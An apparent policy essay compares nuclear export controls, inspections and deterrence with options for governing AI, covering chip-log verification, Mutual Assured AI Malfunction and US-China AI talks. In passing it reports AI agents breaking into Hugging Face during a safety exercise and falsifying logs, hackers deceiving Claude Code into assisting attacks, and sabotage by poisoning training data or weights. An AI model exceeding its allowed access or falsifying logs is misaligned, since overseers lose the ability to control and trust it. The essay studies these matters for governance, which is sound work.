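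The second list covers dual-use goods, such as very precise machine tools and unusually strong metals. The group added it in 1992, with about 65 items, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. Inspectors had just discovered that Iraq had equipped its secret weapons programme partly with industrial goods like these. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Material and Related Technology* base listing on whether an item could make a "major contribution" to a nuclear explosive or to fuel production outside safeguards.

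Suppose a firm that makes car gearboxes applies to buy a listed machine tool. Officials in the exporting country ask what the firm wants it for, where it will be installed and whether gearboxes need such precision. They also check the firm's past purchases and its government's nuclear record. The firm has to promise not to use the machine for nuclear explosives. If the officials refuse the sale, they tell the other members, who should consult the exporting country before selling the firm the same kind of tool. Officials can therefore approve a machine for one buyer and refuse it to another.

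### What the Khan network got past

In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch company linked to the European enrichment consortium Urenco. According to The Dispatch (2021), he stole centrifuge drawings there, then led Pakistan's purchasing of parts by taking advantage of weak European and Japanese controls on dual-use equipment. He also took a list of the companies that made the components. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2006), Khan was a "brilliant shopper, trade expediter and salesman, not a great technologist", and governments, including the American one, were to blame for failing to close gaps in their export rules.

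The drawings crossed the border in one trip, but Pakistan still needed roughly a decade to buy or make the parts and enrich enough uranium for a bomb.

Khan later became a seller, and his network supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges, enough to enrich uranium for nearly 15 bombs a year, according to the Arms Control Association. A factory in Malaysia made many of the parts. The network split up shipments and disguised their destinations. In 2003 one cargo went through Dubai, where the smugglers relabelled it "used machinery" and put it on a German-owned ship. Customs officers did not spot the cargo, but the United States had it seized on the way to Libya. According to a press account on OODA Loop, the CIA had infiltrated the factory and followed the shipment by satellite.

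Blackford (2005), writing for the Institute for Science and International Security, listed six weaknesses in the control system. They included countries that enforced the rules badly or stayed outside them, and the lack of any check on where dual-use goods ended up. A smuggler needs only one lax country, and that country may have little reason to change. Malaysia did not adopt comprehensive export controls until 2010, six years after the news about the factory broke.

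This doesn't prove that the controls were useless. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), written for Congress ten years before the network collapsed, concluded that export controls could not completely block proliferation but made it harder. Pakistan's decade of purchases fits that conclusion, though nobody can say how much faster Khan would have been without any controls.

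### Computers that help to design bombs

The United States also restricted exports of fast computers, partly because weapons designers use them. During the Cold War it worked through CoCom, a committee of Western governments that agreed on what to keep from the Soviet bloc. In 1984 it made a separate agreement with Japan, the other leading maker of supercomputers. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, covers this history.

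A state can build its first nuclear bomb without a supercomputer. American scientists designed theirs with slide rules, and an emerging nuclear state could manage with personal computers, according to *National Security Issues and Foreign Availability for High Performance Computer Exports* (1998), a report by GAO, which audits the government for Congress. Fast computers help states that already have the bomb to design smaller and more efficient warheads. Simulations on these computers can also replace some test explosions if designers have data from earlier tests. An Energy Department study concluded in 1998 that China's programme would gain most, especially if states banned testing.

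American officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence above a certain level. For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, the limits were:

| Year announced or set | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
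| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, nearly doubling every year. Military buyers faced lower limits from 1996 until August 2000.

Officials kept raising the limit because more powerful computers kept becoming widely available. In August 2000 they expected an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they set the limit at 28,000. The 2002 limit of 190,000 matched the rating of a popular type of server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer had at least thirty times the computing power that required a licence in 1992.

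Buyers could also link many small machines together. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported that people had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. One Indian centre on the American blacklist of risky buyers was advertising its own cluster design. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one, because without a manufacturer's software the staff had to do much of the scheduling by hand. AI coding agents can now write much of that kind of software.

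Controls based on who the buyer was also worked poorly. The 1996 rules relied on exporters to determine whether a customer was military. In 1997 several computers went without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military buyer, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. Russia refused to return the sixteen IBM machines at one laboratory, but after two years of negotiations it moved them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. Congress then required exporters to notify the government before shipping, and officials to visit the computers after delivery. By January 2002 about 700 visits were overdue, some of them to computers that were no longer powerful enough to need a licence.

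GAO concluded that controlling individual machines could not work, and asked for a panel of experts to find another approach. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wanted to abolish the limits. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, thought software controls worked better. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls on computers but that the law required him to keep them.

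GAO also objected to how presidents loosened the limits. In August 2000 the president's report to Congress covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers below the new limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that raising the limit to 190,000 would let countries of concern buy computers they had struggled to build themselves. These criticisms are compatible because successive administrations kept a failing rule in force without working out what they wanted it to prevent.

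The controls may still have slowed some countries. In 1998 GAO reported that China, India and Russia could build only a few weak computers, and that American companies were not losing sales to foreign rivals. Observers put Russia three to ten years behind the West. But Russia's computer makers also had little money and few customers, so export controls cannot explain the whole gap.

### Six weeks without chip-design software

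In late May 2025 the Commerce Department sent letters to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens requiring a licence to supply chip-design (EDA) software to anyone in China. The three companies together had more than 70 percent of the Chinese market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025). The department had usually sent such letters to block sales to particular buyers, but this time it treated the whole country as a military risk. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) explains that copies already installed in China could keep running, but the companies could not send updates or patches.

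The department withdrew the restriction on 2 July. Siemens' *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025) dates the department's letter to the company to 23 May, so the restriction lasted 40 days. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) attributes the restriction to a trade dispute, with Washington retaliating for China's slow approval of rare-earth exports.

The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether the United States could deny China this software for long. Chip designers need updated software for each new manufacturing process, so a ban of several years might have hurt. The episode also gave Chinese companies another reason to develop their own software. According to Xataka's *El último eslabón que le faltaba a Huawei para prescindir de Occidente*, one company linked to Huawei says more than 20,000 engineers use its tools, but nobody has independently confirmed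 the figure. Another company promised to deliver a program by early 2024 that corrects distortions in chip printing, and has hardly been heard of since.

In a criminal case from the same month, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to supplying design tools to China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university that the United States had blacklisted in 2015 for using American parts in supercomputers believed to simulate nuclear explosions. According to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, Cadence exported tools at least 59 times to a customer that some of its staff knew was the university under another name. Its head of sales in China told colleagues to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters. University staff also downloaded software from Cadence's website.

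The electronic design automation (EDA) software on sale was three steps away from the bomb. It helps to design chips, the chips go into a supercomputer, and the supercomputer simulates the explosion. An AI system that writes better EDA software would add a fourth step. A rule that covered every tool this far from a weapon would cover most of modern industry, so the American rules focused on the buyer and depended on the seller's honesty.

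### Lithography machines

Controls on the machines that print the finest chip patterns have lasted far longer than those on EDA software. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, stopped ASML's first sale of an extreme ultraviolet machine to China at the last minute, and ASML has still not shipped one there. ASML is the only commercial supplier, each machine needs ASML's engineers to keep it running, and the machines are too large to hide in a container of spare parts.

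Chinese chipmakers turned to ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines, which print coarser patterns. Engineers can make advanced chips on them by exposing the same silicon several times, though this costs more and produces more rejects. Huawei's Ascend AI chips are made this way. The Netherlands began restricting some of these machines in 2023 and added two older models in September 2024, but Chinese companies still bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026. More than 300 are probably running in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

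The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, aims to close this gap. The version introduced in April 2026 would have banned sales of immersion machines, the more advanced type of deep ultraviolet machine, and stopped ASML from servicing those already in China. A House committee later approved a narrower text, but neither chamber has passed the bill. The Dutch government rejected it in November as an intrusion on its sovereignty. Servicing may now matter more than sales. China's two big memory makers have bought enough machines for three years of expansion, but without ASML's maintenance Chinese factories would produce more and more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

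Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, argues that the MATCH Act would slow China but not stop it, and would speed up Chinese work on rival machines. ASML earned a third of its 2025 revenue in China, so he has an obvious interest in opposing the bill. But The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China* also cites a July report that a Chinese company had begun making an immersion machine, although analysts doubt that China can produce many soon.

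### Four tests for an AI design tool

How well these controls worked depended on whether officials could recognise the item, count it, tell harmless uses from harmful ones, and keep it from a determined buyer for long. The table applies the same tests to AI, with separate rows for models that a company runs on its own servers and for open-weight models.

| Item | Recognise it? | Count it? | Tell uses apart? | Deny it for long? |
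|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plant | Yes | Yes, if declared | Yes, with inspections | Often for decades |
| Precise machine tool | Yes, by measurement | At the point of sale | Only by checking the buyer | Delay only |
| 1990s fast computer | Until people built clusters | Until people built clusters | Poorly | A few years for each level of power |
| EDA software | Yes | Licences, but not illegal copies | Poorly | Not known, after 40 days |
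| Extreme ultraviolet machine | Yes | Yes | Unnecessary under a total ban | Seven years so far |
| AI model on its owner's servers | By testing it | Users and requests | Partly | Until rivals catch up |
| Open-weight AI model | By testing it | No | No | No, once published |

AI has few items like those on the trigger list. AlphaChip was built to lay out chips, but the models that helped to design OpenAI's Jalapeño chip can also write emails and computer games. The dual-use list offers a better method. Inspectors can measure a machine tool's precision without knowing its purpose, and evaluators could similarly score a model on a fixed set of design tasks. Unlike a precision measurement, the score would go out of date, because people can make a finished model more capable by adding software around it, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaEvolve.

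Chips are easier to count than models, but a limit on chips is hard to set. As powerful chips become common, officials face pressure to raise the limit, as they did with computers in the 1990s. Better algorithms create a new pressure to lower it, because fewer chips can then train an equally capable model. In 2000, officials could set the limit for computers just above the performance of those sold in shops. A limit on AI chips set that way would allow more capable models every year.

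An AI company that runs its own model can monitor how customers use it, whereas a machine-tool seller learns nothing more after shipping the machine. The company can read the requests, notice that a supposed maker of hospital scanners keeps asking about radar, and close the account. But customers can lie, as hackers did when they persuaded Claude Code that they were testing defences. They can also split a project into harmless-looking parts among several accounts, much as Khan's suppliers split shipments. And the company may prefer not to look closely at a paying customer, as Cadence's sales staff did.

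Denying rivals access is the control that works least well for AI. Extreme ultraviolet machines have stayed out of China for seven years because only one company makes them and copying one takes an enormous industrial effort. The best open-weight AI models, however, are only months behind the best closed ones. A government can keep the newest model from a rival for a while, as it could with the fastest computers, but the rival would probably have something similar before long.

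### When the tool can be copied or rented

Khan could easily copy his stolen drawings but not centrifuge parts, so controls on parts could still slow him down. Investigators later found electronic plans for a nuclear weapon on computers belonging to members of his network in Switzerland. The Swiss government destroyed the files, but nobody could rule out other copies. Anyone with a copy would still need fissile material to build the weapon.

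An open-weight model needs only chips to run. It doesn't depend on its developer for updates, as chip-design (EDA) software does, and it keeps working indefinitely, though newer models overtake it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules don't solve this problem, because their dual-use list exempts software already in the public domain. Export controls on a model can therefore work only before its weights are published.

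A company that rents out a tool keeps it and can watch the customer and cut off access, which neither the Dutch nor the American government can do with a machine in a Chinese factory. But American export law developed around goods that cross borders. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the owner sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The department's November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies departs from that advice. The department had earlier supported a bill to give it authority over rented computing power, apparently believing it needed one, so the rule may face a challenge in court. The department also maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review.

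The rule is also meant to distinguish between uses. It exempts systems that recommend products or videos because these "do not pose the same national security threat", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This raises the machine-tool problem again, since a customer could use the same rented chips for recommendations and then to train a model. The company renting out the chips would have to check what they were being used for as well as who was paying.

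The same rule abolished the only American export control written specifically for model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports. That control dated from January 2025, and the government never enforced it. Other countries don't have the weights of the leading American models mainly because the companies want to keep them secret, and this will last only as long as the companies can prevent theft.

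## Could nuclear-style treaties, inspections or deterrence govern AI?

Export controls let countries that have a technology withhold it from those that don't. They do little to restrain the leading countries, which in AI are the United States and China. In the nuclear age, the leading states considered handing the technology to an international body, signed treaties with inspections, and threatened one another with destruction. People have proposed AI versions of all three.

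### The plan to give nuclear technology to the United Nations

In early 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and some of its officials were ready to give them up if nobody else could build any. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a public power agency, led a committee that asked a group of experts for a plan. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, led the group. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the group's plan.

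The experts thought that inspections alone would not be enough. They wanted a United Nations body to own every uranium mine, enrichment plant and other dangerous site in the world. Countries could still run power stations on fuel from the UN body. Cheating would then be easy to recognise, because any enrichment plant in national hands would be a violation, whatever its purpose. They also wanted to spread the UN's plants among several countries, so that no state would end up with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

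President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no veto for the great powers, and he left mining and refining to private companies. The Soviet Union would have had to accept a survey of its resources before the United States gave up anything important. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have quit partway through and lost little.

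The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later by proposing the steps in the opposite order. States would first destroy all nuclear weapons within three months, which at the time meant the American ones. Each state would punish its own violators, and the great powers would keep their veto. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice blocked it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and ten years later the two superpowers together had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

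### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several problems would have made the Baruch Plan fail. By mid-1946 American officials no longer expected an agreement and kept negotiating for propaganda. Soviet officials did the same, and also hoped to learn about the American programme. Neither country slowed its work on the bomb during the talks.

Zaidi and Dafoe draw some encouraging lessons. A frightening new technology can turn an extreme idea into official policy within months, and the idea's supporters need not be idealists. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, came to support international control after he found that having the bomb didn't help him in negotiations with the Soviet Union. But such support can be shallow, and it faded within a year.

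The order of the steps would be just as awkward for AI. A freeze on development today would lock in the American lead, while a treaty that began with inspections would let Chinese officials see how the leading American companies work. Boudreaux and colleagues contrast Baruch's plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Hatz, they argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. They doubt a similar AI agreement is likely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance in AI would look like.

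Zaidi and Dafoe argue that such a balance may be harder to find with AI. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a state can be sure of hitting back after an attack, so the superpowers could eventually live with rough equality. Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable point at which more AI stops being useful. The design loop makes a balance even harder to reach, because a leader that expects its advantage to grow has no reason to settle for equality.

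*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* compares three options: a stricter version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, verified limits on AI development, and an international monopoly like the one Oppenheimer's group wanted. It finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology without a ready substitute. When the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, for example, it had thousands of nuclear ones. An AI treaty would therefore have no clear precedent if governments came to see advanced AI as irreplaceable.

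### An IAEA for AI

The IAEA, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, was a much more modest successor to Baruch's plan. It doesn't own the world's uranium mines or enrichment plants, and it inspects only what governments have agreed to let it see. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has backed a similar agency for AI, and so have Altman and Hassabis.

Afina and Lewis doubt that anyone can contain software the way governments contain uranium. In 2023 they also wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk, and that fear of one was distracting governments from harm AI was already doing, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. Their claim about evidence has held up less well than their claim about software, because AI agents have since carried out most of the work in real cyberattacks.

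They suggest other models for governing AI. A regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration could require audits and risk assessments and let companies release AI products in stages. A body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change could collect evidence for governments. The International Telecommunication Union, which regularly revises the world's radio rules, could be a model for keeping AI rules current.

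These approaches suit AI as a product. But a drug regulator steps in when a company wants to test or sell something, and an AI company could keep its best model to itself, use it to design the next one, and never apply for approval. A scientific panel could warn about this but could not inspect the company.

The IAEA has a different weakness as a template for AI, because it mostly inspects states without nuclear weapons. Baker's study of nuclear inspections, discussed below, describes how the nuclear-weapon states volunteered to open some commercial plants, partly to reassure other states that accepting inspections would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. An AI agency built the same way would mostly inspect countries other than the United States and China, where companies train the most capable models. A treaty between those two would be more like the missile agreements between the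 United States and the Soviet Union.

Vermeer (2024) writes in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that the nuclear model may suit AI that could do broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. AI that is dangerous but easy to get might instead need rules like those for genetic engineering. An ability can move from the first group to the second in a few years, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips it requires. An agency that watched only large data centres would lose track of an ability just as it became widely available.

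Supporters can reply that the IAEA also started small. At first it inspected only research reactors. During the 1960s its remit grew to cover all the nuclear sites a state declared, and in the 1990s it began to look for secret ones. According to Baker, governments would once have regarded today's normal unannounced inspections as an intolerable breach of sovereignty. But this expansion took about forty years, and the last step required the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme.

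### Reading the chips' records

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) makes the most detailed case for inspecting AI. It examines the inspection systems for treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties between Washington and Moscow that limited their arsenals, and bans on nuclear testing. The strongest system for each kind of agreement has no known major failure. For instance, a network designed to have about 300 sensor stations detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

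Few states, however, have tested the strongest inspection systems. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while the Additional Protocol was in force there. Under the IAEA's older, weaker agreements, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret nuclear sites without the agency noticing. Iraq did some of its secret work in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting.

For AI, Baker proposes inspecting the chips in large data centres, drawing on a method that the researcher Yonadav Shavit worked out in the same year. It would work roughly like this:

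1. Governments declare their data centres and how many advanced chips each one holds.
2. Each chip keeps a log that nobody can alter without leaving traces. From time to time it records a fingerprint of the weights it is working on, a short number that would change if the weights changed but does not reveal them.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and read their logs.
4. The developer shows what training produced those fingerprints, and a computer that both sides trust repeats small parts of it to check.

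Random checks can catch cheating even when inspectors examine only a small share of the chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 2,000 of them, or 2 percent, for a banned training run. Each chip that an inspector picks at random has a 98 percent chance of not being one of the 2,000. If the inspector checks 150 chips, the chance that none of them was used for the banned run is 0.98^150, or about 5 percent, so the inspector would catch the company about 95 percent of the time.

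Better algorithms make the inspectors' job harder. If efficiency triples each year, the same banned run will need only about 220 chips after two years. Inspectors would then have to read about 1,350 logs to have the same chance of detecting it, unless the treaty covered something other than the number of chips in use.

The inspectors also need to know that a chip is where its owner says it is. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest measuring how long chips take to answer a signal. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the sender, since the signal has to travel there and back. This can show whether a chip is in the right country, but not which building it is in.

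Baker expects companies and governments to object to the cost of inspections and the risk of spying, and replies that states accepted similar burdens for nuclear inspections. Under the New START treaty, Russian and American inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles through soft covers that hid the warheads' design. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting large data centres would be no higher than what states accepted for nuclear safeguards. But the equipment for secure, private chip inspections did not exist when Baker wrote, and would have to be developed before a treaty could rely on it.

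A chip's log would show how much computing went into a model, but not what the model can do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no equivalent of the physical measurements nuclear inspectors rely on, and that researchers trying to work out what goes on inside AI models have not yet produced evidence all experts would accept.

### Three inspections or seven

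Measurements did not settle every nuclear dispute either. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) takes this as a warning for AI treaties, because the numbers reflected political rather than scientific judgements about how much doubt each government could accept.

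If a hundred tremors a year might have been tests and inspectors chose among them at random, three inspections would have had a 3 percent chance of catching a single secret test, and seven would have had a 7 percent chance. Inspectors would have chosen more cleverly, but no small number of visits could have removed the doubt. The treaty that the two governments signed later that year banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which would have needed inspections. Both countries went on testing underground for decades.

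Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China would have to declare any AI training run above a set amount of computing before it starts. A joint office would compare the chips' records with lists of where the chips are, and ask for access if something looked wrong. The agreement would make a surprise less likely without stopping anyone from building anything, so it might be easier to accept than a limit.

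Even under this modest agreement, a company has to show that it is complying by revealing records that may also give away how it trains its models. If it hides the sensitive parts, the other side is left with doubts. AI can help inspectors learn more from the records, but it also helps them work out secrets that the records were not supposed to reveal. Politicians who oppose the agreement can then use any remaining doubt to demand more access. Daley argues that easing one of these problems can therefore make another worse.

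The agreement also assumes that both governments would rather have a warning than the chance to surprise the other. Daley accepts that a state that expected a lasting lead in AI would have little reason to sign.

### What inspectors would see of AI research

Baker's method covers very large training runs on specialised chips, and Baker admits that algorithms and data are harder to track. This is a serious gap because AI helps to design its successors. Much of the research that improves AI takes place between the big training runs, on chips that a company would already have declared.

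| Work on the chips | What the records would show | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training a large model | Thousands of linked chips changing one set of weights for weeks | What the finished model can do |
| Testing new methods on small models | Many short jobs, each far below any limit | Which test found a better method |
| AI agents writing code and analysing results | A finished model producing text | Whether it is working for customers or for the company's own researchers |
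| Sending a new method to another site | Probably nothing | The method itself, which may fit on a few pages |

In 2024, OpenAI's final training runs used about a tenth of its research compute, so a treaty covering only those runs would have missed most of the research. A data centre can also switch from serving customers to research within minutes, whereas a state that diverts low-enriched uranium needs months to turn it into a bomb.

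Governments could ask to see more, for example by requiring records of every job or interviewing staff. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having an AI system read a company's code and commands on site and report only whether the company was keeping to the agreement. The company could delete the AI inspector after each visit, whereas a human inspector might remember trade secrets.

That might solve Daley's problem of secrets leaking along with the evidence, but both governments would have to trust the inspector. If an American company had trained the inspector, Chinese officials would want assurance that it had not learned to overlook American violations. It would also need to recognise dangerous research that nobody had described to it. Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible.

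Another possibility is to limit what chips can do rather than monitor how researchers use them. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose chips that stop working unless their licences are regularly renewed, and that connect only to a fixed group of other chips. A panel of experts would lower the permitted amount of computing whenever a model reached a given level of ability with less computing than before. But the panel could react only to improvements it knew about, so a company that kept a much more efficient training method secret could train a more capable model without exceeding the limit.

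### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Governments that can't agree on inspections might still deter each other. Mutual assured destruction worked only while each superpower could survive a surprise attack with enough weapons left to retaliate. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might have been more willing to attack.

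Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. They argue that a similar standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is already taking shape in AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, because that state could either lose control of a very powerful AI system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else.

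The bid that worries them most is a project that hands AI research over to AI. They imagine an AI researcher that works a hundred times as fast as a person, running in 10,000 copies. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. Rivals could respond with increasingly severe measures:

1. They spy on the developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. They secretly corrupt the training data or the weights, so that the finished model disappoints and nobody is sure why.
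3. They openly attack the computers that run the data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. They bomb the data centre or its power station.
5. They threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests, and more like bombing a country's enrichment plant. Under mutual assured destruction, a country threatens to retaliate for an attack that nobody could miss, while under MAIM it threatens to stop a rival's research project before it succeeds, so it has to guess where the project is heading.

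### Seeing the project and surviving the sabotage

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that such a standoff would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's projects and had the means to sabotage them. AI research that runs on existing chips may look much like an ordinary business from the outside. A government might therefore miss a dangerous project, or attack a data centre that was only running a chatbot.

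Hendrycks and colleagues think spying would solve much of this. They write that one undiscovered flaw in iPhones or in the messaging app Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. The threat of sabotage would also give governments a reason to accept inspections, since a country that showed its data centres were harmless would be less likely to lose them. They compare these inspections to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed planes over one another to look for military preparations.

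Staff messages would probably reveal more about a company's plans than satellite photographs do. But the standoff would then depend on AI companies remaining easy to spy on. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this to some extent. They want companies to protect their models from terrorists but not to attempt security that could keep out a superpower, because they consider such security impractical and likely to provoke attacks.

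*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence is better than a race but warns that deterrence could lead to war. If companies became very good at stopping hackers and saboteurs, the only threat left would be a missile strike, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to improve their cyberattacks so that they never need missiles, to explain in advance how they would respond to each step, and to build data centres far from cities. They also want an understanding that nobody will build data centres deep underground. Building them there would take three to five times as long, which they think would give rivals plenty of time to interfere.

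A successful attack might also achieve less than the attacker hopes. Destroying a data centre destroys its chips, but the weights and training methods are files, and a careful company keeps copies elsewhere. The project could resume once it had enough chips. An attack would delay a country with few chips for much longer than one with many, so the threat would deter China more than the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and hope that states will use the time to agree on ways to check one another's projects.

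### What happened after the strikes on Iran

Governments have sabotaged nuclear programmes many times, which gives some evidence of how well sabotage works. Hendrycks and colleagues point to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2010. The worm changed the centrifuges' speed while showing operators normal readings. Iran replaced the broken machines and later built many more.

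The strikes on Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025 show that governments will attack a programme that has not yet produced a weapon, which supports the idea behind MAIM. But inspectors still can't get into the bombed sites or account for Iran's highly enriched uranium, which supports MAIM's critics. The strikes also didn't end the conflict. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and the stalled war was still among the subjects when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met that September, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

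After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq hid its nuclear work, and in 1991 inspectors found a secret weapons programme that had come close to building a bomb. A company or government that expected an attack on its data centre would have the same reason to hide what it was doing. Sabotage and inspections therefore work against each other, although MAIM relies on both.

Iran is also much weaker than the countries that attacked it, and it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power. A closer precedent is from the early 1960s, when American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but decided against it. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The United States would have far more reason to hold back now that China has nuclear weapons.

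### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, though not about limiting it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American officials went to a 2024 meeting in Switzerland to discuss AI that might escape human control. The Chinese delegation treated this as an academic worry and turned the discussion to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that China naturally sees any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". Soviet officials had seen Baruch's plan in much the same way. In November 2024 the two countries did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

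The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. It changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved so good at hacking that it alarmed both governments.

On 25 September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for the US and China to tell each other about AI incidents. It also announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI), with the next exchange due by November (*US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026). Beijing did not immediately comment. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

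The nearest nuclear precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. It required no inspections or limits on weapons, which is partly why the two governments could agree on it when they couldn't agree on how many test sites to visit. An AI hotline might similarly help with an accident, but it would do nothing about a project that one side was hiding.

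Neither government has said publicly what would count as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely trigger. In a recent example of such a break-in, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

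In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. That would go further than a hotline. If both countries used similar tests, they might one day have comparable results, which the arms control researchers say AI currently lacks. But on 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

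Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen that month. According to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026).

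Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Triolo says that before the warning channel can operate, each government would have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which of those to pass on.

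## What rules fit a technology that speeds up its own development?

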